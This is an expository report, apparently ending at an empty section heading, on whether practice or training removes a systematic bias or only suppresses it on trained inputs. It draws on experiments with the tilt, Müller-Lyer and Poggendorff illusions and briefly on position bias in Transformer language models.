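# Whether repeated training removes a learned bias or only suppresses it on the trained inputs

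## What removing a bias means, and how it differs from suppressing it

A systematic bias is an error with a consistent direction. People make such errors when they look at visual illusions, and artificial neural networks make them when, for instance, they favour the first item in a list. Practice or further training can often eliminate the error on the cases that the learner practised. The training may have removed the source of the error, or it may have suppressed the error by adding a correction that cancels it on those cases and leaves the source in place. Both outcomes produce the same results on the practised cases, so telling them apart requires a different test.

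In the tilt illusion, a patch of vertical stripes inside a ring of left-slanting stripes looks tilted to the right. A person could practise on this figure until their judgments of the patch are correct on average, and then see its mirror image, in which the ring slants to the right. If practice has removed the influence of rings on their judgments, the new figure should not mislead them. If they have only learned to shift every answer a little to the left, it should mislead them more than it would have before they practised.

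### Bias, scatter and the psychometric curve

For an input x (one particular figure, say) the bias is the mean signed error:

B(x) = average answer to x − true value for x

If clockwise tilts count as positive, a person who on average reports a vertical patch as tilted 3 degrees clockwise has a bias of +3 degrees on that figure. Their answers also vary randomly from trial to trial, which is a different kind of error. If this scatter has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the average of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of only 0.4 degrees. Averaging more answers doesn't reduce the 3-degree bias.

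Bias is a property of a learner on an input, and its size and sign can change from one input to the next. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, had ten people turn a line until it matched the orientation of a striped patch, and plotted the bias and the scatter separately for every orientation. When the ring around the patch contained only noise with no orientation, people still exaggerated small tilts away from vertical and horizontal. A slanted ring changed both curves, most of all for patches whose orientation was close to the ring's. A single measurement therefore gives B(x) at only one input, and training that brings it to zero there does not necessarily bring it to zero at other inputs.

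In many experiments, people choose between two answers, such as "tilted clockwise" and "tilted anticlockwise", instead of estimating the tilt in degrees. The experimenter then plots the share of "clockwise" answers against the true tilt. The result is a psychometric curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0% to near 100%. Its midpoint, where the two answers are equally common, gives the bias. Its slope gives the sensitivity, which is how small a difference in tilt the person can reliably detect, and a steep slope means little scatter.

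If a ring adds 3 degrees to a patch's apparent tilt, the patch has to lean 3 degrees anticlockwise to look upright, so the midpoint lies at −3 when the bias is +3. The signs agree when the experimenter keeps the patch with the ring fixed and varies a bare patch that appears just before or after it in the same place. Zhang and Li (2020) used that arrangement in *Improved fidelity of orientation perception*. They took the bias from the 50% point of the curve and the discrimination threshold from half the distance between its 25% and 75% points, so a single block of trials gave them both measures. Training may steepen the curve without shifting it, or the reverse.

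A shifted curve does not reveal where the shift comes from. Let θ be the true tilt, p the amount by which the figure distorts what the person sees, d any constant lean in how they turn what they see into an answer, and σ the scatter. With bell-shaped scatter,

share of "clockwise" answers = Φ((θ + p + d) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The midpoint lies at −(p + d), so the experimenter learns the sum and nothing about its parts. An experiment in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* shows how easily d can move. Observers judged whether the middle one of three blurred dots lay above or below the line through the other two. In one condition they guessed freely when unsure, and in another they always answered "up" when unsure. The rule shifted the whole curve and left its slope unchanged, although nothing about the dots or the observers' eyes had altered.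 *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* states the general point in terms of signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such choices: behaviour fixes the position of the decision boundary relative to the internal responses, and never the absolute position of either.

In a trained learner, a measured bias of zero is equally consistent with p = 0 and d = 0 or with p = +3 and d = −3, so that measurement alone can't show whether training removed the bias or only suppressed it.

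Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, simulated the second possibility. They were concerned with animal research, where experimenters cannot ask a monkey what it sees and have to reward it for its answers. Their simulated learner judged the direction of a moving target against three backgrounds. One background distorted the perceived direction by 20 degrees, another by 10 degrees the opposite way, and the third not at all. The learner could adjust its decision boundary separately for each background but could not change the distortions. When it was rewarded for the physically correct answer, the measured biases vanished after about 20 sessions of 990 trials each, even though the distortions were as large as at the start.

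It is harder to establish whether real animals do the same. Dong and colleagues rewarded one monkey according to their running estimate of what it perceived, which removed its incentive to compensate. Its biases showed no significant trend over more than 50 sessions. In an earlier study with random rewards, the same animal's biases had shrunk over a similar period. This difference is consistent with the earlier decline being compensation. But the comparison involves only one animal, and the backgrounds in the later experiment pulled the perceived direction towards their own motion, while those in the earlier study pushed it away.

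### Removal, suppression, transfer and specificity

In this report, removing a bias means that the error is gone from every input on which it occurred, that it does not return, and that the learner does not relearn it faster than they first learned it. Faster relearning, which psychologists call savings, is a sign that some of the old learning survived. Suppressing a bias means that the error is gone from the trained inputs, but its cause remains and can produce the error again on other inputs or at a later time.

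"Every input on which it occurred" is a demanding standard, because the range of those inputs depends on the source of the bias. The traditional account of the tilt illusion attributes it to inhibition between brain cells that respond to neighbouring places and similar orientations. *Which Way Is Down?* (Tomassini, Solomon and Morgan, 2014) presents a rival account, in which a tilted surround turns the viewer's whole frame of reference. Only the rival account clearly predicts errors about things with no orientation, such as the position of a dot on an imaginary clock face. If it is right, the source of the error remains in a person who has stopped misjudging stripes but still misplaces dots.

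Transfer is a change in error on inputs outside the training, and specificity is the lack of transfer. Both terms come from research on perceptual learning, which mostly studies gains in sensitivity rather than the loss of a bias. In the vernier task, people judge whether the upper of two vertical lines lies to the left or right of the lower one. They improve with practice, but according to *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, their performance returns to its starting level when the display is rotated by 90 degrees. *Orientation Transfer in Vernier and Stereoacuity Training* describes an older experiment by Fiorentini and Berardi, in which participants went from near chance to near perfect at telling two striped patterns apart. None of the gain transferred to patterns rotated by 90 degrees, or to patterns with stripes half or twice as wide.

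Two papers suggest that the specificity of learning does not directly reveal where the learning took place, so a gain confined to one orientation need not sit in cells tuned to that orientation. Webb, Roach and McGraw (2007), in *Perceptual Learning in the Absence of Task or Stimulus Specificity*, trained 24 people either to line up three elements or to judge the midpoint between two, with the elements arranged vertically or horizontally. Learning transferred to a different task and a different arrangement, provided that both judgments ran along the same spatial axis. An apparent failure to transfer may therefore come from a poor choice of new input. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* proposes that learning is specific because, during training, nothing stimulates the cells for the untrained condition and no attention goes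 to them. On that view, a person can learn something general and still fail to apply it in a new place. If a bias persists on a new figure, then, training has not removed it, but the persistence alone does not show which part of the system still holds the error.

### Learned errors and wired-in errors

Some biases come from experience, and further experience might in principle undo them. Others may come from how a system is built. Training that doesn't change how the system is built can at most suppress such a bias by adding a correction that opposes it.

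In human vision, it is often unclear whether a bias is learned or innate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads that point inward and the other in arrowheads that point outward. Cross-cultural studies by Segall and colleagues in the 1960s reported that the effect was strong in American students and weak or absent in some other societies. A popular explanation was that people learn it from living among the right-angled corners of buildings. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false, partly because non-human animals show the illusion and people born blind show it once surgeons restore their sight. They conclude that it comes from old and innate biases in visual processing. They also note, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor stressed, that someone who has measured the lines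 and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

Even if the effect is innate, experience could change its size. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports average errors over four illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, of 20.1% for children in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. The difference between groups is real, but the Cameroonian children still made sizeable errors. These results could arise if upbringing makes an inborn error larger or smaller, or if the groups differ in how much attention they pay to surroundings. The origin of the error is still disputed, and it may be partly inborn and partly learned. If so, training might remove one part of the error and only offset the rest.

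### Three learners with the same score

Suppose surround A makes a vertical patch look tilted 3 degrees clockwise, and its mirror image, surround B, makes it look tilted 3 degrees anticlockwise. Three learners practise with surround A alone until their average error there is zero. Surrounds no longer affect how the first learner sees the patch. The second has learned to turn every answer 3 degrees anticlockwise. The third has learned the same correction but applies it only when surround A is present.

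| | Bias with surround A (trained) | Bias with surround B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | +3 | −3 |
| Source of the error gone | 0 | 0 |
| Constant counter-turn | 0 | −6 |
| Correction tied to surround A | 0 | −3 |

Tests with surround A cannot distinguish the three learners. Their curves there have the same midpoint, and the same slope if their scatter is equal, so more trials would only measure the same zero bias more precisely. Tests with surround B do distinguish them. The constant counter-turn causes the most visible errors. That learner is now twice as wrong on the mirror image as before, and errs by −3 degrees on a vertical patch with no surround, which they used to judge correctly.

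Dong and colleagues describe a way to separate perceptual distortion from a lean in answering in such scores. If two surrounds distort perception by equal and opposite amounts and the lean is the same for both, half the difference between the two scores gives the distortion. This works for the learner with the constant counter-turn, where half of 0 − (−6) is 3 degrees, the full original illusion. For the learner with the correction tied to surround A, it gives 1.5 degrees, although the illusion is still 3. The method fails there because it assumes one lean for all figures, and this learner has two. Dong and colleagues state this assumption and design their rewards so that the animal has no reason to break it, but ordinary training towards the right answer does give it a reason.

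Even scores of 0 with both surrounds do not prove that the bias is gone. A fourth learner might have learned the rule "move the answer 3 degrees towards the slant of whatever ring is there", and would pass both tests with the illusion intact. A weaker surround that distorts by only 1 degree would expose the rule, because the learner would overcorrect by 2 degrees. This is why the definition of removal covers all affected inputs and later relearning, and why a good result on one new figure can only make removal more likely.

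### The same question for neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training repeatedly shows the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Developers usually train a network first on a huge and varied collection, such as internet text for a language model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with the kind of answer the developer wants. Each adjustment depends only on the chosen examples, but it can also change the outputs on other inputs as a side effect, because the same weights process those inputs too. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data, as when a network trained on one hospital's X-ray images has to read those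 of another hospital with different machines. If the test examples come from the same pool as the fine-tuning examples, a perfect score corresponds to the zero with surround A. Switching to the mirror-image surround is a small distribution shift.

Networks also have something like fixed wiring. Most language models are Transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention, repeated in each layer. Usually, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Such models tend to give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and too little to the middle. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace much of this to the architecture. In their mathematical model, the mask shifts influence towards the earliest tokens, because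 information from the start of the text can move forward again at every layer. Two other features shift influence towards the latest tokens: the direct path that carries each token's own content past the attention step, and methods of encoding position that favour nearby tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, their calculated influence profiles lay at an average distance of 0.09 from the measured ones, compared with 0.62 for an earlier account that left out the direct path. The calculation uses attention patterns from trained models, so the close match does not separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of what the models had learned.

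The two contributions can also depend on each other. In an experiment in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the training data favoured the first and last positions equally. Networks with an explicit encoding of position learned the bias at both ends, with or without the mask. A network with the mask but no such encoding could learn only the bias towards the beginning. That pattern did not appear when the training data favoured no position, so here the architecture limited which bias the network could learn from the data. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the mask. It could therefore reverse what the network learned from the data, but it can only set weights that counteract the mask's own bias towards the beginning.

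## Practice with line illusions

Psychologists have known since the 1890s that people who judge a visual illusion many times tend to make smaller errors by the end. This effect, called illusion decrement, often occurs without feedback, and sometimes when participants only look at the figure for a few minutes. Most of the research uses figures made of a few straight lines, which an experimenter can easily reverse or redraw to test for transfer.

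### The two figures and how experimenters measure the error

The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length. The line whose fins fold back over it, as on a double-headed arrow, looks shorter than the line whose fins spread away from it. Many experimenters join the two lines end to end so that they share a middle arrowhead. The participant slides this arrowhead until both halves look equal, and the error is its distance from the true midpoint.

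Dewar (1965), in *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement*, used a joined figure 20 cm long. In one group of ten students, whose figure had 3 cm fins set 30 degrees apart, the mean error fell from 11.8 mm on the first trial to 8.3 mm on the thirtieth. Individual results varied widely, and not every student improved. One student's error fell from 9.2 mm over the first five trials to 3.0 mm over the last five, while another's rose from 9.8 mm to 17.4 mm.

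In the Poggendorff figure, a straight slanted line passes behind an upright bar, and its two visible pieces look misaligned. Predebon (1990), in *Illusion decrement and transfer of illusion decrement in obtuse- and acute-angle variants*, drew the bar as two parallel lines 4 cm apart. Participants marked where the slanted line would meet the far parallel line if it continued, and he measured how far the mark was from the correct point. Before practice, his groups typically missed by 9 to 16 mm.

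### Whether practice abolishes the illusion

The claim that practice can abolish the Müller-Lyer illusion goes back to Charles Judd's *Practice and its effects on the perception of illusions* (1902). Judd and a second observer who knew nothing of the theories compared the two lines day after day without learning how large their errors were. According to Dewar, the illusion disappeared for both of them after nearly 1,000 trials. Max Meyer's notice in the *Literaturbericht*, the review section of a German journal, mentions only a considerable reduction. Meyer adds that early in practice both observers believed they were ignoring the fins completely, although their settings showed otherwise.

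Judd then swapped the left and right sides of the figure for the second observer, whose error became larger than before. Judd attributed the increase to practice, because the observer made these judgments with relative certainty. A larger error is what one would expect if the observer had learned a fixed shift to one side, like the constant counter-turn in the tilt example. An observer who had learned to disregard the fins would have done equally well on both versions of the figure.

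The evidence comes from one person, who may also have learned something more general, since according to Dewar's summary further practice quickly overcame the illusion on the reversed figure. Practice also carried over to figures with different angles and lengths, but a fixed shift in judgement would have helped there too, because those figures produce an error in the same direction as the practised one.

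The improvement also fades. Dewar cites Seashore and colleagues (1908), who retested two people two years after training and found the illusion back at full strength. Mountjoy (1962) found that the illusion had partly returned after 48 hours and fully returned after six months. Practice had not removed the error in these people.

In 1950 Wolfgang Köhler and Julia Fishback argued that learning had nothing to do with the decrement. They proposed that steady viewing changes the electrical resistance of the brain tissue that responds to the figure, an effect they called satiation. Satiation would build up fastest in the narrow space between two fins and push the corner away from it, making the line that looks too short appear longer and the other line appear shorter. They reported that just staring at the figure halved the illusion, and that the illusion returned when they turned the figure by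 180 degrees. Some of their participants ended with an illusion in the opposite direction, whereas learning should stop once the error reaches zero.

Woodworth and Schlosberg (1954) replied that people get used to judging a figure in one orientation, and that some settings must fall below zero when the average is zero. Animal experiments also counted against the theory of electrical currents. Lashley and colleagues put gold foil on the visual cortex of monkeys, and Sperry and Miner inserted mica plates into the visual cortex of cats. Either procedure should have disrupted the currents, but the animals kept the visual discriminations they had learned. However, Köhler and Fishback's observations do not depend on their theory. A decrement that disappears when the figure is rotated and sometimes overshoots zero looks more like an opposing correction than a loss of the illusion.

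An experiment by Moed (1959) suggests that people can learn a better correction than a fixed shift. Moed turned the figure by 180 degrees on every other trial. Satiation would then build up equally on both sides of each corner and have no effect, and a fixed shift would help on one trial and hurt on the next. The illusion still decreased substantially. Judd's observer had practised with one orientation and Moed's participants with two, so perhaps people learn a fixed shift only when it works on every practice trial. Alternatively, Moed's participants could have learned a separate correction for each orientation.

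By 1965, Dewar had seen 100 practice trials cut the illusion by as much as half. He predicted that three or four such sessions would bring it close to zero, though he allowed that it might level off first. He tested this with 500 trials in *Effect of length of oblique lines and prominence of the horizontal line* (Dewar, 1967). The illusion shrank but did not disappear, and it approached zero only when he drew the horizontal line more prominently than the fins. His thesis had shown that a prominent line weakens the illusion before any practice, so people who judged that figure probably started with less error.

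### The argument for a structural remainder

Girgus, Coren, Durant and Porac (1975) extended practice with two forms of the Müller-Lyer figure over five days. The illusions levelled off at different sizes. The researchers attributed what remained to the structure of the visual system and thought practice could not reduce it.

Coren and Porac (1984), in *Structural and cognitive components in the Müller-Lyer illusion assessed via Cyclopean presentation*, set out the reasoning behind this. They divide the causes of an illusion into structural and cognitive ones. Structural causes include blur in the eye's optics and inhibition between neighbouring nerve cells. Cognitive causes are habits of judgment, such as confusing the length of a line with the length of the whole figure. Practice, they argue, corrects the habits and leaves the structure alone. If S is the structural part of the error and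 C the cognitive part,

error before practice = S + C

error after practice = S + r

where r is whatever part of C has survived. Coren and Porac acknowledge that r may not be zero, so the error after practice gives only an upper limit for S. From such measurements, they and their colleagues attributed 40% to 50% of the Müller-Lyer illusion to structure.

Even this upper limit holds only if practice does nothing but remove parts of C. If people also learn a compensating shift k, the error after practice is S + r − k, and S may be larger than the error that remains. The error could then be zero with the structural part fully intact. On this reading, Judd's zero and the levelling-off that Girgus and colleagues found are compatible, and only a test with a reversed figure would show whether people had learned k.

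To check their estimate, Coren and Porac set the figure 5 cm in front of many randomly placed angles of the same size and shape. People who looked with both eyes saw the figure float in front of the other angles. People who looked with one eye saw only a jumble, with red dots marking the points to compare. In the one-eyed view, the figure's corners could still cause blur and inhibition, but the overall arrangement that triggers the misleading habits was hard to see.

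Forty volunteers took part in four groups of ten. The first group viewed the hidden figure with one eye, and the second viewed it with both. The third group viewed the plain figure with one eye, and the fourth viewed it with both. The illusion began at 19% of the line's length in the first group and averaged 40% in the others. Everyone then moved their eyes from dot to dot for five minutes. The illusion hardly changed in the first group. In the other three, which could see the whole figure, it declined until none of them differed reliably from the first. The structural share was 47% by both methods.

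The agreement is impressive but not conclusive. The clutter may have weakened the illusion in ways other than hiding the arrangement. People who can hardly pick out a figure may also be unable to learn from it, which would explain the flat result without any fixed structure. The match also holds at five minutes, but earlier work over days and weeks suggests the illusion can keep shrinking. If it had done so here, a later measurement would have given a smaller remainder.

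Alternatively, practice in these studies may have been too short or too narrow. Dewar's 500 trials count against the idea that people only needed more repetitions, although Judd's observers had about twice as many. It is harder to rule out that the practice was too narrow. The illusion may have levelled off at different sizes in the two forms used by Girgus and colleagues because the line is harder to separate from the fins in one of them, and more varied practice might have changed both levels.

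Explaining the illusion to people can also reduce their error further than practice alone. According to Dewar, Mountjoy (1965) told one group correctly how the illusion works, and their error fell to near zero in fewer than 25 trials. Error did not decrease in a group that he misinformed, and a group that he told nothing had an intermediate result. So people who know which direction to correct in can bring their error well below the supposed structural remainder within one session, although their settings do not show whether the lines also came to look equal. The level at which error stops falling is therefore the limit of uninstructed practice, and a structural remainder is one possible explanation of that limit.

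### Transfer to altered figures

In the final experiment of Dewar's thesis, 56 students made 50 judgments of a Müller-Lyer figure with its fins either 60 or 120 degrees apart. After a five-minute rest, half of each group made 50 more judgments with the 60-degree figure and half with the 120-degree figure. Surprisingly, students who had practiced on the 60-degree figure showed a smaller error on the 120-degree figure than those who had practiced on the 120-degree figure itself (p < .05). Among students who finished with the 60-degree figure, it made no reliable difference which figure they had practiced on.

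Dewar explained this by attention. Narrow fins lie close to the line and make it hard to isolate, so people have to look more analytically, and they keep doing so with the easier figure. People need little effort with wide fins and learn little from them, and the illusion hardly shrank during practice with the 120-degree figure. This explanation also fits his finding that the error on the 120-degree figure kept falling after 60-degree practice.

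A fixed sideways shift could also explain much of this result. The error fell more during practice with 60-degree fins, so students who practised with them may have learned a larger shift and kept making it in later trials. Each student saw the figure in only one left-right orientation, so the shift would always have been in the correct direction. If Dewar had reversed the figure for the last 50 trials, a fixed shift would have increased the error, while analytic attention would still have reduced it.

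In other experiments, practice transferred between figures and tasks that looked or felt quite different. Parker and Newbigging (1963) replaced the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer figure with circles, and practice on the new figure reduced the original illusion, more so after more trials. Rudel and Teuber (1963) had people judge the Müller-Lyer figure by touch as well as by sight, and practice in either sense reduced the illusion in the other. A change in the early stages of vision would not easily explain transfer from touch to sight, but a new way of attending could, and so could a habit of shifting one's judgments in one direction.

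Porac and Coren (1985), in *Transfer of illusion decrement*, asked which changes to a figure limit the transfer. In three experiments with the Müller-Lyer figure, transfer was unaffected by changes to local elements or by people's awareness that the figures differed. It varied with changes to how the parts related to one another. The decrement therefore seems to depend more on the figure's overall arrangement than on particular marks. However, a new arrangement may also mislead people for partly different reasons, in which case even completely removing the first error would transfer only in part.

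### Predebon's experiments with the Poggendorff figure

The slanted line in the Poggendorff figure makes both acute and obtuse angles with the upright lines. To test whether both kinds contribute to the illusion, Predebon had people inspect a partial figure with only one kind, then measured how much the illusion in the standard figure had shrunk.

In his first experiment, 44 students marked the standard figure once at the start and again after each of five one-minute intervals. Three groups spent the intervals moving their eyes between the slanted lines of a figure, and a fourth group saw no figure.

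| Figure inspected between marks | Fall in the illusion |
|---|---|
| Complete figure | 55.6% |
| Acute angles only | 21.5% |
| Obtuse angles only | 17.6% |
| None | 9.3% |

Subtracting the 9.3% that occurred without inspection leaves the partial figures with about 26% and 18% of the complete figure's benefit. The decrement seems to transfer weakly between related figures.

Predebon's second experiment used a more common design, in which people marked the standard figure only before and after practice with a partial one. The acute-angle group improved from 15.7 to 10.2 mm, while the obtuse-angle group did not improve (14.1 mm before and 14.2 mm after). In a third experiment, inspecting the complete figure reduced the illusion in both partial figures, though each group had only five people.

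Predebon's fourth experiment undermined the other three. Ten people inspected two slanted lines without the upright lines that complete the Poggendorff figure, so they had no illusion to practise against. Yet the measured illusion in the standard figure fell almost as much as it had after inspection of the complete figure. Some participants said they saw a white slanted line crossing the uprights when they made their marks. Predebon suspected that this was an afterimage, a trace that remains after long viewing. It would have shown them where to put their marks, improving their answers without changing the illusion itself.

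He could not explain every result this way, since the obtuse-angle figure in the second experiment also contained slanted lines but produced no decrement. Still, the fourth experiment shows that error can fall during inspection without any change in the processes that cause the illusion.

Predebon ran his fifth experiment on a computer. Participants used a mouse to move a small marker along the far upright and were not told where to look. Because the marker and their eyes kept moving, a stable afterimage was unlikely to form. Four groups of 11 each made 24 adjustments with a different figure: the standard figure, one of the two partial figures, or the slanted lines alone. After a two-minute break, all four groups made 24 more adjustments with the standard figure.

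The error fell during practice in every group except the one that practiced on slanted lines alone. After the break, the three groups that had improved were still slightly but reliably better on the standard figure than before practice, and the fourth was not. Predebon concluded that acute and obtuse angles both contribute to the illusion, because practice with either helped as much as practice with the complete figure.

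The evidence for transfer is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When Predebon compared all four groups directly over the last 24 trials, he found no reliable difference, even though one group had practised without an illusion. More importantly, the standard illusion recovered almost completely during the two-minute break. Predebon could not explain the recovery, though he noted that MacKay and Newbigging (1977) had seen something similar over five minutes. He argued from it that people had not just become better at lining things up, since such a skill would be unlikely to disappear in two minutes. The same reasoning suggests that practice had not lastingly removed the illusion.

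### Looking, judging and attending

Practice combines looking at the figure, judging it and perhaps trying to concentrate on one part of it. Predebon separated these activities in five experiments, reported in *Decrement of the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff illusions* (2006). Some participants scanned the figure between judgments, and others saw it only while judging it. The illusion always shrank substantially for participants who kept scanning. For the others, it shrank when judgments were at most 20 seconds apart and generally did not change when the gap was longer.

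A longer pause removed the effect, which should not have happened if each judgment added a little lasting learning. The result fits better with a change that builds up while people look at the figure and fades when they stop. But the effects of practice can also accumulate over days, so a quickly fading process probably works alongside a slower one.

In one exception to this pattern, the illusion decreased with a gap of 40 seconds if the experimenter told people to ignore the fins and attend to the line. Attention could therefore replace continued viewing. Earlier studies summarised by Dewar also link attention to a smaller illusion. Benussi (1904) greatly reduced the illusion by telling people to look at the line rather than the whole figure. Noelting (1960) found that people whose errors shrank tended to report fatigue from visual concentration, while those whose errors stayed the same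 said the task took little effort.

An improvement that comes from attention falls between removal and suppression. While a person concentrates on the line, the fins may have less influence on what they see, and this could help with a reversed figure as well as the practised one. But if the improvement depends on effort, the illusion will return when the person looks casually. An experimenter could test for this by giving participants a distracting second task after practice.

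Coren and Porac propose that eye movements help people improve without being told their errors. When people scan the figure, their eyes overshoot the ends of the line that looks too long and undershoot the ends of the line that looks too short. Each small corrective movement gives them information about the illusion. Coren and Porac cite several studies in which restricting eye movements greatly reduced how much the illusion shrank with practice. But Dewar's review includes an experiment by Selkin and Wertheimer (1957) in which the illusion shrank equally fast with and without a fixed gaze.

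Participants may also change their answers without any change in what they see. Day (1962) asked some people to make the two lines look equal and others to make them physically equal. With free viewing, only those who aimed at physical equality improved over 50 trials. Other experimenters have found a decrement when they asked about appearance, so Day's result does not show that every decrement comes from guesswork, but it does show that the instruction can determine whether one occurs. People who judge a famous illusion dozens of times also have plenty of opportunity to work out what the experimenter wants, and psychologists call the resulting changes in their answers demand effects.

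### Whether radiologists see illusions differently

Radiologists and radiographers spend years judging the size and shape of things in cluttered images, far longer than any laboratory practice. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) compared 44 of them, with an average of 12 years' experience, with 107 students. Both groups judged the Müller-Lyer figure and three other size illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. In Shepard's tabletops, two identical parallelograms drawn as tables look different in shape.

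Participants had to choose the larger of two targets, and in the scored trials the illusion always made the smaller one look larger. The experts chose correctly more often with the Ebbinghaus figure (49% against 29%) and the Ponzo figure (61% against 52%). The groups did not differ on Shepard's tabletops. With the Müller-Lyer figure, the experts did better only when the lines differed in length by 28% or more (96% against 87%). At smaller differences, where the illusion should matter most, the groups scored about the same. The experts' advantage with the Müller-Lyer figure could therefore come from less scatter or fewer careless answers as easily as from a smaller bias.

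Wincza and colleagues suggest that experts learn to focus on the relevant part of a medical image and ignore the rest, and that this habit extends to other pictures. This is close to the analytic attention that Dewar proposed. Transfer from X-rays to circles would be much broader than any seen in the practice experiments. In a University of Cumbria press release, *The experts that can outsmart optical illusions*, Wincza went further and said the research suggests that training makes experts less susceptible to illusions.

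A comparison of two groups cannot establish that reading medical images weakens illusions. People who already see details accurately may be more likely to choose radiology, or to stay in it. The experts were also older, at 36 years on average against 22 or 23, although age did not predict accuracy in the study. Neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day reliably predicted the experts' scores, although one might expect more experienced experts to do better if reading images gradually weakened illusions. The benefit could come early in training and then level off. A study could detect this by testing the same trainees before and after their first years of practice.

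## Training against the tilt illusion

The tilt illusion is a better test of transfer than most line figures because experimenters can rotate its centre and surround separately. The training experiments are few and small. In the most detailed one, practice cut the illusion roughly in half and the improvement lasted for months, but what people had learned is much less certain.

### Halving the illusion without feedback

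Zhang and Li showed people two small striped patches, one after the other, for a tenth of a second each. One patch sat inside a ring of stripes tilted 45 degrees away from it. The other had no ring, and its true tilt differed from the ringed patch's by 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees in either direction. People pressed a key to report whether the second patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of the first, and got no feedback. They trained for five days, 672 trials a day, and took a shorter test the day before training and the day after.

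In the first experiment, ten people practised with a patch at 55 degrees inside a ring at 10 degrees. Their average bias fell from 4.02 to 2.14 degrees, and their discrimination threshold, the measure of sensitivity, fell from 4.02 to 2.07. Four months later the bias was still 2.14 degrees and the threshold was 2.28. The reduction in line illusions has often faded much sooner, in one case within two minutes.

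Zhang and Li report the same starting value, 4.02 ± 0.42 degrees, for the bias and the threshold, although they are different quantities. One of the two may be a copying error, more likely the bias. Elsewhere they give the fall in the threshold as 1.94 degrees, which fits a start of 4.02, but their text doesn't confirm the bias figure. The test statistic for the bias also fits poorly with the reported margins of error. Together they imply that people with larger illusions before training tended to have smaller ones afterwards (a correlation of about −0.45), whereas the same calculation for the second experiment gives +0.82. With ten people, the negative correlation could still be chance. The main result doesn't depend on the questionable bias figure, because the second experiment found a similar fall, from 4.45 to 2.08 degrees.

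A habit of favouring one key cannot explain the fall. The bare patch came first on half the trials and second on the other half, so a preference for answering "clockwise" would have shifted the measured bias in opposite directions on the two halves. If people learned to correct their answers, the correction must have been specific to the ringed patch. They could have learned one even without feedback. With a bias and a threshold of 4 degrees each, the ringed patch would have seemed to lean to the same side of the bare patch on about two trials in three, and someone who expected an even mixture could have adjusted for that.

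### Whether the improvement depends on the surround

In the second experiment, ten new people took a test on three configurations, each pairing a centre angle with a surround angle. They then trained for five days on one configuration, a centre at 55 degrees in a surround at 100 degrees. Each of the other two kept one part of the trained figure and turned the other part by 90 degrees. After a second test, everyone trained for five more days on those two configurations.

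| Configuration | Bias after stage 1 | Bias after stage 2 | Threshold after stage 1 | Threshold after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 55°, surround 100° (trained in stage 1) | 2.08° | – | 2.39° | – |
| Centre 55°, surround 10° (trained in stage 2) | 2.90° | 1.81° | 2.42° | 2.14° |
| Centre 145°, surround 100° (trained in stage 2) | 2.93° | 2.50° | 3.11° | 2.31° |

Zhang and Li concluded that the gain in sensitivity was specific to the angle of the centre, and that the gain in accuracy was specific to the angle of the surround. The thresholds after stage 1 support the claim about sensitivity. The threshold was almost as low with the trained centre and a new surround as it was in the trained configuration, and it was clearly higher with a new centre.

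The biases do not show the matching pattern. After stage 1, the bias was 2.93 degrees with the familiar surround and 2.90 degrees with the new one, so the claim about the surround depends on how far each bias had fallen since the first test. The bias fell reliably less with the new surround than in the trained configuration (p = .029), while the fall with the new centre did not differ detectably from the fall in the trained configuration (p = .85). But since the biases with the familiar and new surrounds ended at about the same level, they could have fallen by different amounts only if they had started at different levels.

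Zhang and Li describe the starting biases as comparable. But if the changes varied about equally between people in all three configurations, the published test statistics imply starting biases of roughly 3.5 degrees with the new surround and 5 degrees with the new centre. That gap could reflect a real difference between the configurations or chance, since each starting value came from ten people doing 224 trials each. If the bias with the new centre started high by chance, it would have fallen further on the second test without any learning.

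Stage 2 gives the claim some independent support. Practice reduced the bias by 1.09 degrees with the new surround (p = .006) but by only 0.43 degrees with the new centre (p = .25), perhaps because people had less left to learn about a surround they already knew. Only the first reduction was significant, but that does not show that the two differ. The difference between them is 0.66 degrees, about 1.4 times its standard error if the two changes were unrelated across people, so chance could easily have produced it. The configuration with the new centre also ended with the larger bias, even though people had by then practised with its surround for ten days.

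The results suggest that people did not simply learn to correct by a fixed angle in one direction. The surround was 45 degrees to one side of the centre in the trained configuration and 45 degrees to the opposite side in the other two, which reversed the illusion. Training reduced the bias in the trained configuration by about 2.4 degrees. If people had applied that same correction in the other two configurations, their bias there would have grown to about 6 degrees or more. If they had applied it only when the surround was at 100 degrees, the bias would still have grown in the configuration with the new centre. Instead, both biases were below 3 degrees after stage 1.

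One explanation for the improvement is that the surround had come to influence people less. Another is that they had learned to move their answers towards the slant of the ring, which would reduce the illusion in either direction. They could also have learned a correction for the trained figure alone and improved on the other two because they had taken the first test. Because of that last possibility, Zhang and Li dropped the first test from their next two experiments.

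### Practice on size and on brightness

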